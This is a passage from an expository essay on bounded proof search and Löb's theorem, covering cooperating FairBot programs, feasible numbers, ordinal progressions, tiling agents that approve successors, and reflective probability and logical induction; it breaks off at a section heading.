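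The players are now programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot searches all proofs of at most k symbols for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues call this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when FairBot plays a copy of itself, and neither they nor Critch got it right at first. It looks as if each program must wait for the other until both searches run out, since the first cooperates only if it can prove that the second will, and the second cooperates only if it can prove that the first will.

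Both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The system can therefore prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once from the source code. By the bounded Löb theorem, it can then prove p(k) for all large k. For a particular large k, the proof is about log k symbols longer than a fixed length, so it fits within the limit and both programs find it.

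If each program tried to predict the other by running it, each simulation would start another, without end. A proof avoids this regress because it doesn't have to reproduce the other program's search. It can use the fact that the search checks every text of up to k symbols, and so will find a proof within that limit if one exists. Neither program has to act first, because both can rely on the same finite proof. If k is very small, the proof exceeds the limit and both programs defect.

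If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, since there is no proof that a defector cooperates. It can also cooperate with an opponent that isn't an exact copy of it. Earlier programs cooperated only with opponents whose code was identical to theirs, so adding a comment to one of them made both defect. Critch extends the theorem to programs with different code, as long as each one searches through longer proofs when its opponent is longer. If the work of checking grows linearly, it is enough for the limit on proof length to grow with the square of the opponent's length.

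The logic does not inherently favour cooperation. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot gives a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of this more generous program defect against each other for large k. Duclaux and colleagues show that when the generous program plays FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects, whatever k is. Swapping the two words turns any proof into another of the same length, so one program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and the two must act differently. FairBot must be the one that defects, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

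Self-reference can also defeat the purpose of a rule. Consider a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell wrote that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against everyone. Any proof that the program will defect also proves the conditional, because the condition "I cooperate" is false. Finding that proof makes the program defect, so the statement that it will defect satisfies the premise of Löb's theorem whatever the opponent does.

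These programs have a limit on proof length, but searching every text within it would take an absurd amount of time. Nobody has run two FairBots through a complete exhaustive search at the lengths the theorem concerns to see what they do. A cleverer search might help in particular cases, but no general remedy is known. Pudlák cites a theorem by Atserias and Müller that even for Resolution, no polynomial-time method can reliably find proofs close to the shortest length unless P equals NP.

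### A computer-checked proof

The function E describes how much work a system needs to check its own proofs. Critch did not specify E but expected it to be linear for practical theorem provers, and later versions of the theorem assumed that it is. The argument requires reasoning about E within the system, so a rough estimate made from outside is not enough.

Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", and proved the bounded Löb theorem for it in the programming language Lean. They replaced the linear assumption with a proven polynomial bound of degree 16. The proof of this bound takes up about 96,000 of the formalisation's 159,000 lines. AI agents wrote most of the code, but this doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, because a small core program in Lean checks them all.

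A polynomial is good enough because the proofs being checked are very short compared with k. In line 3 above, the proof has s symbols, and s only needs to be somewhat larger than log k. A fixed power of log k still grows more slowly than k, so it fits within the limit once k is large.

But "large" may mean very large. Suppose we ignore all constants and only require that the work of checking a proof of log₂ k symbols be less than k. If the work is ten times the length of the proof, k has to be at least about 60. If it is the length to the power of 16, k has to be more than 3 × 10³². k has to be this large only for this argument to guarantee cooperation, and a better bound or a different proof might show that cooperation starts at a much smaller k. The theorem establishes that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

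### Does a cut-off make Löb's theorem irrelevant?

Real provers always have a cut-off on proof length, and there is some truth to the objection that Löb's theorem then no longer restricts them. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a PA proof of at most k symbols. For any particular k, PA proves □ₖφ → φ for every sentence φ, including false ones. If φ has such a proof, PA proves φ and therefore the implication. If it doesn't, PA can verify this by checking every text of at most k symbols, and the implication holds because its condition is false.

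The restriction reappears as a lower bound on proof length. Critch's argument also works for a single k and a single sentence φ. If □ₖφ → φ has a proof so short that checking it takes well under k symbols, the argument turns that proof into a proof of φ. So if PA does not prove φ, every proof of □ₖφ → φ has at least about k^ε symbols. When φ is 0 = 1, the implication amounts to Con(PA, k), and the bound is Friedman's.

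With partial truth predicates, the length of the proof needed to show that proofs of up to length k are reliable is at most polynomial in k. A prover with a cut-off can therefore establish that its shorter proofs are reliable by using longer ones, but it cannot have a short proof that covers every length. FairBot is a program with a cut-off, so the bounded theorem determines what it does.

### When a search fails

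FairBot's success against its copy depends on its search finding a proof. Failed searches are harder to reason about. Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So, assuming the system is sound, the search fails and the program defects. The statement "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. It plays the same role as δ(k) in Friedman's argument.

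A proof that the search failed would also prove that the program defects, so it too must have more than k symbols, or very nearly that many. This matters when one program's choice depends on another program's failed search. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that searches for a proof that it is facing one particular program, and cooperates unless it finds one. Against FairBot the search fails, so the opponent cooperates. But FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, within k symbols, that a search of k symbols fails.

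Nobody knows whether it can. If it could, the system would also have a proof of its own consistency up to slightly less than k symbols, and this proof would be only slightly longer than k. The known lower bounds do not rule out such a proof, and the known upper bounds do not guarantee one. Duclaux and colleagues still listed the question as open in November 2026. They studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs. The outcome for the other nine depends on whether certain proofs of this kind fit within the limit.

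### How large the limit must be

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. The general question is how long the shortest proof of P, the conclusion of Löb's theorem, might be when the premise □P → P has a proof of k symbols. Löb's argument has to check the proof of its self-referential sentence only once, and that check is polynomial, which suggests that the answer is polynomial too. But a usable answer requires explicit constants for a specific proof system.

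For FairBot, Levine asks for an explicit k above which two copies cooperate, using a repaired version of Critch's cooperation argument. At least two steps in the original need more support than Critch gives them, including one about the inequalities between budgets. Critch argues that one function eventually exceeds another and then uses this within the system's own proof, so the system must be able to prove it too. Levine calls this requirement "internal domination". Even a true inequality may not be provable. For instance, the inverse of the function F from slow consistency grows without limit, though extremely slowly, and PA cannot prove that it does. If f(k) is log k multiplied by this inverse, f eventually exceeds every multiple of log k, but PA cannot prove that either. When two FairBots play each other, the limit is k and the inequalities are much more elementary, but calculating a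 threshold still requires proving them in the chosen system.

The other step occurs only in the argument for programs with different code. Critch states the specialising rule for the case where the system has already proved that a general statement has a proof of some fixed length N. The cooperation argument applies the rule when such a proof is only supposed to exist and its length varies with k, so the system has to prove the rule as an implication that holds for every N. This gap looks easy to fill because Critch's justification of the rule does not depend on the value of N, but the extra proof adds to the constants.

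Levine suggests starting with an experiment that runs the bounded search for two explicit programs in a weak proof system and records the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for longer programs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with their length. No such figures exist yet, so the limit two FairBots need might be a few thousand symbols or more than any computer could store.

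## How finite reasoners handle infinite domains

The bounded Löb theorem yields one finite proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy for every sufficiently large k, which covers infinitely many programs. Finite texts cover infinitely many cases throughout mathematics, and logicians have found several ways to achieve this. Some require almost nothing of an agent, while others require knowledge it may have no way of getting.

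### One template for infinitely many axioms

Peano arithmetic (PA) has infinitely many induction axioms, but they all come from one axiom schema, which is a template with gaps for a formula. An agent that reasons in PA stores only the template. When it needs induction for a particular formula, it copies that formula into the gaps. The work of copying grows only with the length of the formula, and any one proof uses finitely many instances.

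No finite list of axioms could replace the induction schema of Peano Arithmetic (PA). *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) gives this as the reason no single formula of PA can express complete induction.

Chow describes a program that searches for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Running it will never show that the search is futile, but a short proof does. If a² = 2b², then a is even, say a = 2c, and so b² = 2c². The numbers b and c are then a smaller pair with the same property, and repeating the step would give smaller and smaller positive numbers forever, which induction rules out. Chow imagines a strict formalist who can check every line of this proof but regards the symbols as meaningless, and so has no conclusive reason to expect the search to fail. An agent can use the proof to draw a conclusion about all the cases only if it takes the axioms to be true of numbers.

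Induction does not make the domain infinite. *The Undeclared Posit of Potential Infinity* (2026) points out that Robinson arithmetic has no induction axiom but still requires infinitely many numbers, and that finite structures can satisfy induction. For example, take a clock with five positions, 0 to 4, where 0 follows 4. If 0 has a property, and so does the position after any that has it, then all five do, so induction holds. The clock violates a different axiom, that 0 is not the successor of anything.

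### Finite models for infinite theories

A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms hold. Peano arithmetic (PA) has no finite model, but it has a close counterpart in which every finite set of axioms has one. Jan Mycielski called such theories locally finite. In *Analysis without actual infinity* (1981), he constructed a locally finite theory, FIN, that is strong enough for the mathematics used in natural science. He later extended the method to any consistent first-order theory.

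*Mycielski's finitized theories* (Hazen, 2003) explains that the translation adds infinitely many new predicates and uses them to restrict every "for all" and "there is". *Indefinitely large finite sets* (Eberl, 2018) describes the restrictions as finite sets M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, each containing the one before.

Suppose a theory orders its objects by size and has the axiom "for every x there is a larger y". No finite collection satisfies this, since its largest member would need a larger one. The translation replaces the axiom with a series:

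- For every x in M₀ there is a larger y in M₁.
- For every x in M₁ there is a larger y in M₂.
- For every x in M₂ there is a larger y in M₃, and so on.

Any finite part of the new theory contains only finitely many of these axioms. Three objects are enough to satisfy the first two, with M₀ = {0}, M₁ = {0, 1} and M₂ = {0, 1, 2}. No object is larger than 2, but none has to be until we add the third axiom, which requires only one more object.

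Erasing the restrictions from the theorems of the new theory gives back every theorem of the old one. An agent can therefore use a theory of infinitely many objects without representing infinitely many. In any one proof, "there is always a larger number" only has to supply another number each time the proof requires one. Eberl goes further and interprets the original formulas over growing finite sets without translating them, provided that one uses only finitely many instances of each schema at a time.

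The finite models can still be far too large to build. Suppose the theory has a code for every ordered pair of objects, and different pairs have different codes, as in PA. Then if one set has n objects, the next needs at least n². If M₀ has two objects, M₆ has at least 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion. An agent would have to work with the sentences instead of building the models, but the sentences are awkward too. According to *Infinity and Continuum in the Alternative Set Theory* (2023), Mycielski warned that doing analysis in FIN is clumsy.

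The translation also does not remove doubts about a theory's consistency. If the original theory is inconsistent, some proof derives a contradiction from finitely many of its axioms. The translated proof derives a contradiction from the translations of those axioms, so they have no model. Knowing that the translated theory is locally finite therefore requires knowing that the original theory is consistent.

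### Feasible numbers

Another approach is to write the agent's limits into the axioms. In 1971 Rohit Parikh added to PA a property F, for "feasible", with these axioms:

- 0 and 1 are feasible.
- If x and y are feasible, so are x + y, x × y and every number smaller than x.
- A certain enormous number is not feasible.

The induction schema does not apply to formulas that contain F. If it did, a few lines would prove every number feasible.

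A theory is inconsistent if it says that 1 is feasible, that adding 1 to a feasible number gives another feasible number, and that some particular positive whole number is infeasible. Repeatedly adding 1, starting from 1, eventually reaches the number that is supposed to be infeasible. Whether a bounded agent will find the contradiction depends on how large that number is.

Suppose we take as an axiom that one million is infeasible. If we refute it by repeatedly adding 1, the refutation takes about a million steps, or eleven and a half days at one step a second. For a trillion, it would take almost 32,000 years. Doubling makes the refutation much shorter. One million in binary is 11110100001001000000. We start from 1 and read the remaining 19 digits from left to right, doubling at each digit and then adding 1 if the digit is 1. This refutes the axiom in 25 steps, with 19 doublings and 6 additions.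 The same method reaches any number with d binary digits in at most 2(d − 1) steps, and it reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in only 1,000.

*Looking from the inside and from the outside* (Carbone and Semmes, 1996) shows that reusable lemmas can prove much larger numbers feasible. Let P(k) be the statement that whenever x is feasible, xᵏ is feasible. The multiplication rule gives P(2). Applying P(k) twice takes x to xᵏ and then to (xᵏ)ᵏ, so P(k) implies P(k²). Four rounds take P(2) to P(4), P(16), P(256) and P(65,536). Since 2 is feasible, so is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. After n rounds the method reaches 2^(2^(2ⁿ)). Robert Solovay found proofs with more layers of nested quantifiers, and each layer adds another exponential.

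Parikh therefore needed a number too large for any such trick to reach, and chose a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels high. Sazonov (2013) notes in *Ultrafinitism* that a tower of 1,000 levels would be too low, because one can derive its feasibility in the theory. For the higher tower, Parikh proved that any derivation of a contradiction is impossibly long, a property that Sazonov (1995) calls practical consistency. Parikh also showed that any arithmetic statement with a sufficiently short proof in the theory is true.

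An inconsistent theory proves everything, but Parikh's result shows that a bounded agent could still rely on one as long as it keeps its proofs short. To do so, the agent needs a guarantee like Parikh's, which comes from an argument made outside the theory. Failing to find a contradiction so far does not provide that guarantee.

Parikh's number is also a poor match for the ordinary idea of feasibility. Nobody could count to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹, and Sazonov regards "all feasible numbers are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰" as intuitively true. Keeping that axiom means dropping closure under multiplication, because multiplying 2 by itself enough times gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It also means restricting the logic so that an agent can no longer freely prove a conditional and then use it with modus ponens. A may then imply B and B may imply C without A implying C. The agent would lose the ability to reuse lemmas, which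 keeps most practical proofs short.

Parikh's theory becomes consistent if we weaken its last axiom to the claim that some number is infeasible, without naming one. Its models then contain nonstandard numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones. Every ordinary number is feasible in these models, so the axiom no longer describes a limit that a real agent would meet. Dean's *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites* (2018) uses such models to explain vague words such as "heap". Adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, just as adding 1 in these models never takes a number from feasible to infeasible.

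*Feasible constructivism* (2026) restricts which operations are allowed, rather than which numbers. It accepts a construction if a computer can carry it out in time polynomial in the length of the input. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is acceptable, since its binary numeral has only 1,001 digits. The operation that takes an arbitrary x to 2ˣ is not, because writing the result takes about x digits, exponentially more than writing x. The criterion is clean, but it concerns how the number of steps grows with the input, whereas a real agent can take only a fixed number of steps. A procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a ten-digit input.

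### Finite theories for a finite universe

Agents may not need infinite domains. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* starts from a physical estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, so an environment in it has finitely many possible states. If histories have limited length and probabilities have limited precision, there are also finitely many possible policies, agent programs and properties of them. The theory of these objects is consistent, complete and decidable, so a computation could settle every question in it. Hibbard concludes that agents can do without Peano arithmetic and so avoid the problems that Gödel's and Löb's theorems raise. A chapter of Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues for the same restriction to finite sets.

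The logic is correct. Gödel's argument needs an unlimited supply of numbers, and some of Willard's self-verifying systems also drop the assumption that every number has a successor. The difficulty is the amount of computation required, all of which has to take place inside the same universe.

Hibbard's theory is decidable because one can replace "for all x" with a long "and" that has one clause for each possible x, and "there is an x" with a long "or". A statement about all states of a 100-bit memory expands into about 10³⁰ clauses, and statements about policies can expand into far more. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no choices and receives one bit of information after each of the first nine. Each choice can depend on the bits received so far, so a policy has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. That gives 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. A sentence about all of them expands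 into far more clauses than the universe has bits, even for an agent this simple.

The agent could instead look for short general proofs, which finite theories also have. But completeness then helps it very little, because although every true sentence has a proof, many of those proofs may be too long to write down.

Self-reference also limits reasoners with finite memory. A program with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so it either stops within 2ⁿ steps or repeats a state and runs forever. In principle, one can always find out which. But suppose a decider with n bits of memory could do this for every program that needs n bits or slightly more. The familiar program that does the opposite of what the decider predicts would need only the decider's n bits plus a little room for text, so the decider should be able to handle it, but gets it wrong. A correct decider for all programs that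 fit into the universe would therefore have to occupy nearly the whole universe.

Hibbard grants much of this and suggests that inaccurate models of the environment and limits on memory and speed are more serious problems for agents than Gödel's theorem. In Hibbard's framework, the resources needed to find the best model grow exponentially with the length of the agent's history, so the agent has to approximate.

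Peano arithmetic is a useful approximation. It lets an agent prove once that a + b = b + a for all numbers, without knowing how large the universe is. Observation will never force the agent to adopt it. *The Undeclared Posit of Potential Infinity* argues that no bounded agent can certify that a domain is infinite, because any evidence it could hold would also fit a large enough finite domain.

### Climbing through the ordinals

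Artemov's simpler example of a selector proof used the theory obtained by repeatedly adding consistency statements to PA. PAₙ is the theory after n additions, so PA₀ is PA, and PA_ω is the union of all the PAₙ. An agent that accepts PA_ω can then add Con(PA_ω) to get PA_ω₊₁, and so on through the ordinals.

To reason about infinite ordinals, the agent needs finite names for them. Chow describes names built only from brackets and commas, which cover the ordinals that Gentzen used to prove PA consistent. The name of 0 is [ ], 1 is  , and 2 is [[ ], [ ]]. The name of ω is [ ], and that of ω + 1 is [ , [ ]]. To compare two names, the agent finds the first place where their entries differ, and the name with the larger entry there is larger. If they agree until one runs out, the shorter name is smaller. So ω is larger than every finite number, because its first entry is 1 and finite numbers have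 only 0s as entries.

Comparing names is mechanical, but knowing that every descending series of names ends is not. For series produced by a program, PA can prove this for any fixed depth of bracket nesting. It cannot prove it for all depths at once, because PA could then complete Gentzen's argument and prove its own consistency.

Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939, using programs as names for ordinals, much as Alexander's ranking of agents does. For example, a program that lists names for 0, 1, 2 and so on is a name for ω. Turing proved that for any true statement that all numbers pass some mechanical test, such as "program P never stops", there is a name for ω + 1 for which the resulting theory proves the statement. Despite the theorem's apparent power, Turing judged that it "as usual is of no value", a remark that *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*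 (2024) quotes.

The construction explains why:

1. A program L lists theories. At step n it checks whether P stops within n steps. If P does not, L lists PAₙ.
2. If P does stop, L lists a theory V instead. Let U be the union of everything L lists, and let V be U with Con(U) added. L can refer to V because, by Kleene's theorem, it can use its own text.
3. V proves that P never stops. For suppose P stops. Then L lists V, so U contains V and therefore proves Con(U). By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent. But Con(U) is an axiom of V, so P never stops.

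If P never stops, L lists PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, U is PA_ω, and V is PA_ω₊₁, which is sound. If P stops, U and V are inconsistent, so V proves every statement, including the false one that P never stops. V therefore proves that P never stops whether or not it does. The agent can trust this proof only if it knows that L is a correct name for ω. L is a correct name exactly when P never stops, so the agent must already know the answer to trust the proof.

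Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result in 1962 with a stronger principle than consistency. For every formula φ(x), each new theory adds the axiom that for every number x, if the previous theory proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true. With suitable names for the ordinals that index the theories, these progressions prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof that makes the limitation clear. For each sentence φ of arithmetic, they construct a computable ordering that has no infinite descent exactly when φ is true. PA can verify that it is an ordering, but recognising that it represents an ordinal is the same problem as finding out whether φ is true.

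They also determine how long a progression is needed to prove φ. If φ begins with "for all" and alternates between "for all" and "there is" in 2n + 1 blocks, an ordering of type ωⁿ + 1 is enough. These orderings are very short for the purpose. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) recounts that Turing had hoped to measure the depth of a theorem by the ordinal needed to prove it. But even a hard theorem needs only a short progression if one can choose the ordering to suit it.

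Turing suggested a partial remedy, which was to allow only carefully selected names. With natural systems such as Chow's brackets, the length of a progression does reflect the strength of a theory, and logicians use it to classify theories, though they have no agreed general definition of "natural". But an agent that settles on a single name loses completeness, as Pakhomov and colleagues note. The resulting theory is consistent and has mechanically recognisable axioms, so by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem the theory cannot prove every true statement of Turing's kind.

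A bounded agent can therefore climb as far as it can recognise the names of ordinals, which is also why Alexander's ranking counts only the programs that an agent knows to be such names. If the agent can't prove that P never stops, it might still have a justified degree of confidence that P never stops, like the confidence logical induction assigns to sentences nobody has yet proved or refuted. It would then have reason to trust V only to that degree.

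## Whether an agent can trust its own later conclusions

An agent that makes plans relies on conclusions it has not reached yet. If it leaves a decision until tomorrow, or builds another agent to carry on its work, it assumes that the later reasoning will be good enough. In mathematical models of both cases, Löb's theorem blocks most trust of this kind when an agent acts only on proofs. Agents with degrees of belief can do better, but so far only with unrealistic amounts of computation or strong assumptions about what they know.

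### An agent that builds a copy of itself

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, and so on, like repeating tiles on a floor. Suppose a parent agent reasons in a formal system T and takes an action only if T proves it safe, meaning it either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing that matters. The parent is considering building a child that reasons in T and follows the same rule.

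The parent can read the child's program, so it can prove that the child never acts without a proof. For every action a,

child does a → □Safe(a).

To approve the child, the parent has to prove something slightly different:

child does a → Safe(a).

The missing step is □Safe(a) → Safe(a), and by Löb's theorem T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. Suppose pressing a certain button is dangerous and T can prove it. The parent would then have to show that the child will never find a proof that pressing the button is safe. But if T is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. If T is sound, the child will not press the button, but the parent cannot prove this.

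If the parent worked out everything the child would do and checked each action, it would do all the child's thinking itself, and there would be little point in building the child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to approve the child on general grounds, without predicting its particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

One way to satisfy the principle is to give the child a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus, for each formula φ(x), the axiom that for every number x, if Tₙ proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true. A parent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a child that reasons in T₉, which can approve a grandchild that reasons in T₈. The tenth descendant reasons in PA and cannot approve a successor as strong as itself. A parent that reasons in the union of all the Tₙ can choose any n for its child, but the child's line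 still reaches PA after at most n more generations. Extending the sequence to higher ordinals also fails, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The descendants also lose mathematical ability. PA can prove that, for every starting number, there is a PA proof that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0. With the new axioms of T₁, this implies Goodstein's theorem, which a descendant that reasons in PA cannot prove.

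### Repairs to the proof-based agent

Suppose we loosen the rule for actions, so that an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. By this definition, T proves that if it can prove an action acceptable, then the action is acceptable. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so T proves that every action is acceptable, including pressing the dangerous button. These proofs don't require a proof of safety, although it might seem that any such chain of proofs must end in one. The definition amounts to Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability, with a safety clause that makes no difference.

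Another idea is a sequence of systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, in which each system has axioms stating that whatever the next one proves is true. This would allow an endless line of successors, all equally strong. But S₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in S₁ by raising every index by one. Its axioms about S₁ therefore also imply that whatever S₀ itself proves is true, and by Löb's theorem this makes S₀ inconsistent.

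In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first repair, Sₙ trusts Sₙ₊₁ provided that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, each system can check its own number by computation and then trust its successor, so the chain of trust continues indefinitely. But S₀ cannot prove that every number passes this check, so it cannot raise all the indices at once. The resulting system is consistent.

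An agent that reasoned in S₀ could rely on its successors, but it would falsely believe that set theory is inconsistent. S₀ can prove that if every number passed the test, S₀ would trust itself and be inconsistent. From this it derives that some number fails the test, which means that set theory is inconsistent.

The second repair adds a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number and, for each formula φ, an axiom that if κ > 0 and the system proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a child proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The system is consistent because its axioms hold for every value of κ, by induction. The new axioms hold trivially when κ is 0. If the axioms hold when κ is n, then everything the system proves is true when κ is n, so the axioms also hold when κ is n + 1.

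This version has no false beliefs about set theory, but its guarantees last only for κ steps. The agent cannot prove that κ is large, or even that it is above 0, although an outside observer can see that the agent's reasoning is correct for a million steps or a billion. It is hard to say what κ would stand for in a real agent's beliefs.

### The objection from ordinary software

Critics have objected that undecidability rarely causes trouble in practice. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will crash, but engineers routinely prove that particular programs won't, partly by writing programs that are easy to check. A self-modifying agent could likewise require a proof that each proposed change is safe. It would reject some safe changes that have no proof, but many provably safe changes would remain.

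Defenders of the research reply that the model already starts from this proposal. They say the difficulty is that the rule forbids even the most ordinary change, replacing the agent with a copy that follows the same rule, and not that there are too few provable changes. They also doubt that informal confidence is enough for an agent that modifies itself very often. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, a billion changes will include about a thousand harmful ones.

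The reply is correct about the rule, but the critics are right about a large class of changes. To install a faster sorting routine, for example, an agent needs to prove that the output is always in order, which it can do from the code. The obstacle arises only when a successor's safety depends on whether what it later proves is true.

A limit on proof length also helps somewhat. T can prove that its proofs of up to k symbols are reliable, using a proof of length polynomial in k, so a parent can vouch for a child with a lower limit. But if the polynomial is k², ignoring constants, a parent with a limit of 10¹² symbols can vouch for a child with a limit of 10⁶, and that child for a grandchild with a limit of only 1,000. Each generation is again weaker than the last, this time because its proofs must be shorter. A linear bound would slow the decline a lot.

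### Logics that avoid Löb's theorem

An agent might escape the obstacle if its beliefs violated at least one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. One condition is introspection, meaning that if the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief either assume introspection or imply it. In S5, the standard logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. Together these properties imply introspection. If self-referential sentences are added to S5, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent knows every sentence, true or false.

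Ahrenbach's alternative keeps four principles: knowledge is true, knowledge implies belief, beliefs do not contradict each other, and an agent knows every theorem of the logic. It replaces both kinds of introspection with "reasonable belief", the principle that an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. A stronger principle, that agents believe they know whatever they believe, would reintroduce introspection.

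These changes block the proof of Löb's theorem but not the proof of Montague's theorem, which doesn't use introspection. The new logic keeps both principles that Montague's theorem requires, so a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence" still produces a contradiction. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents should allow such sentences. The principles for belief alone are consistent with self-reference, because they all hold if "believes" is read as "true" in Friedman and Sheard's theory of truth, which is consistent and allows self-reference.

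The proposal does little to help the parent that reasons in T. Such an agent cannot drop the introspection axiom, because PA can verify any proof the agent has. Ahrenbach presents the logics as a model of agents that learn about the outside world, and as a complement to Critch's cooperating programs, which depend on a version of Löb's theorem.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

Most beliefs come in degrees, and degrees of belief allow a kind of self-knowledge that truth and proof do not. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz consider an agent that assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ. The language has a symbol for P, so "P(φ) is less than 0.5" is also a sentence with a probability. The probabilities must be coherent, meaning that every theorem gets probability 1 and the usual laws of probability hold.

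Their reflection principle says that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

If the agent gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and even between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small uncertainty is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let λ be equivalent to "P(λ) is less than 0.5". If P(λ) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that it was below 0.5, and so certain of λ, which would make P(λ) equal to 1. If P(λ) were 0.8, the agent would be certain that λ was false, and P(λ) would be 0. The only consistent value is 0.5. The agent is then certain that P(λ) is within any given margin of 0.5, however small, but gives even odds on whether it is slightly below. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, the agent would have to be certain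 that P(λ) was exactly 0.5, and therefore that λ was false, which contradicts P(λ) being 0.5.

To prove that such probabilities exist, Christiano and colleagues look for an assignment that is right about itself:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments. The average of two coherent assignments is coherent, and so is the limit of a sequence of them.
2. Say that an assignment Q is right about P if, whenever a < P(φ) < b, Q gives probability 1 to the sentence that says so. For every P there is such a Q. One can interpret the symbol for P as P itself, and give probability 1 to the sentences that are then true and 0 to the others.
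3. If two assignments are right about P, so is their average.
4. Suppose that P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, while Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, each right about the corresponding P, approach Q. Then Q is right about P. For if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for all large n, and those Qₙ give the sentence that says so probability 1.
5. Under these conditions, a general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P is right about itself.

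Line 4 fails without strict inequalities, because the values Pₙ(φ) could approach 0.5 from above without ever being equal to it.

The agent cannot consistently believe that it satisfies the reflection principle. Let μ be equivalent to "P(μ) is less than 1". If P(μ) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of μ, so P(μ) must be 1. Since the agent is certain of μ, it is also certain that P(μ) is less than 1, which is false. If it also believed that it was coherent and satisfied the reflection principle, it could repeat this argument and derive a contradiction. The construction also does not include a method for computing the probabilities, and no program could compute them all.

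### Prices on sentences

A bounded agent can't be expected to be coherent. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a proof exists, and a coherent agent has to be certain of that digit without doing the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a computer program can meet. The agent's probabilities may be incoherent on any given day, as long as no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them.

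The model is a market that opens once a day. By day n, a theorem prover has produced a finite list of theorems. The agent sets prices between $0 and $1 for finitely many sentences, and all other sentences have a price of $0. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7.

A trader is a program that produces a trading rule for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The rule determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any prices, and small changes in price must lead to small changes in the order. A trader's holdings have one possible value for each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence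 of prices that no trader exploits.

This requirement has many consequences. Suppose a program can quickly list an endless series of theorems whose proofs are extremely long. If their prices stayed near 80 cents, a trader could buy a share in each, wait for the proofs, and make about 20 cents every time. So the price of the nth theorem on day n has to approach $1, however long the theorem prover takes to prove it. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

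Logical inductors also learn to trust PA to a limited extent. If PA is consistent, the price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows, for any computable function f, however fast f grows. The same holds for stronger consistent theories, such as set theory. But the price of the general statement that PA is consistent settles strictly between $0 and $1, because neither that statement nor its negation contradicts PA.

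### How the prices are computed

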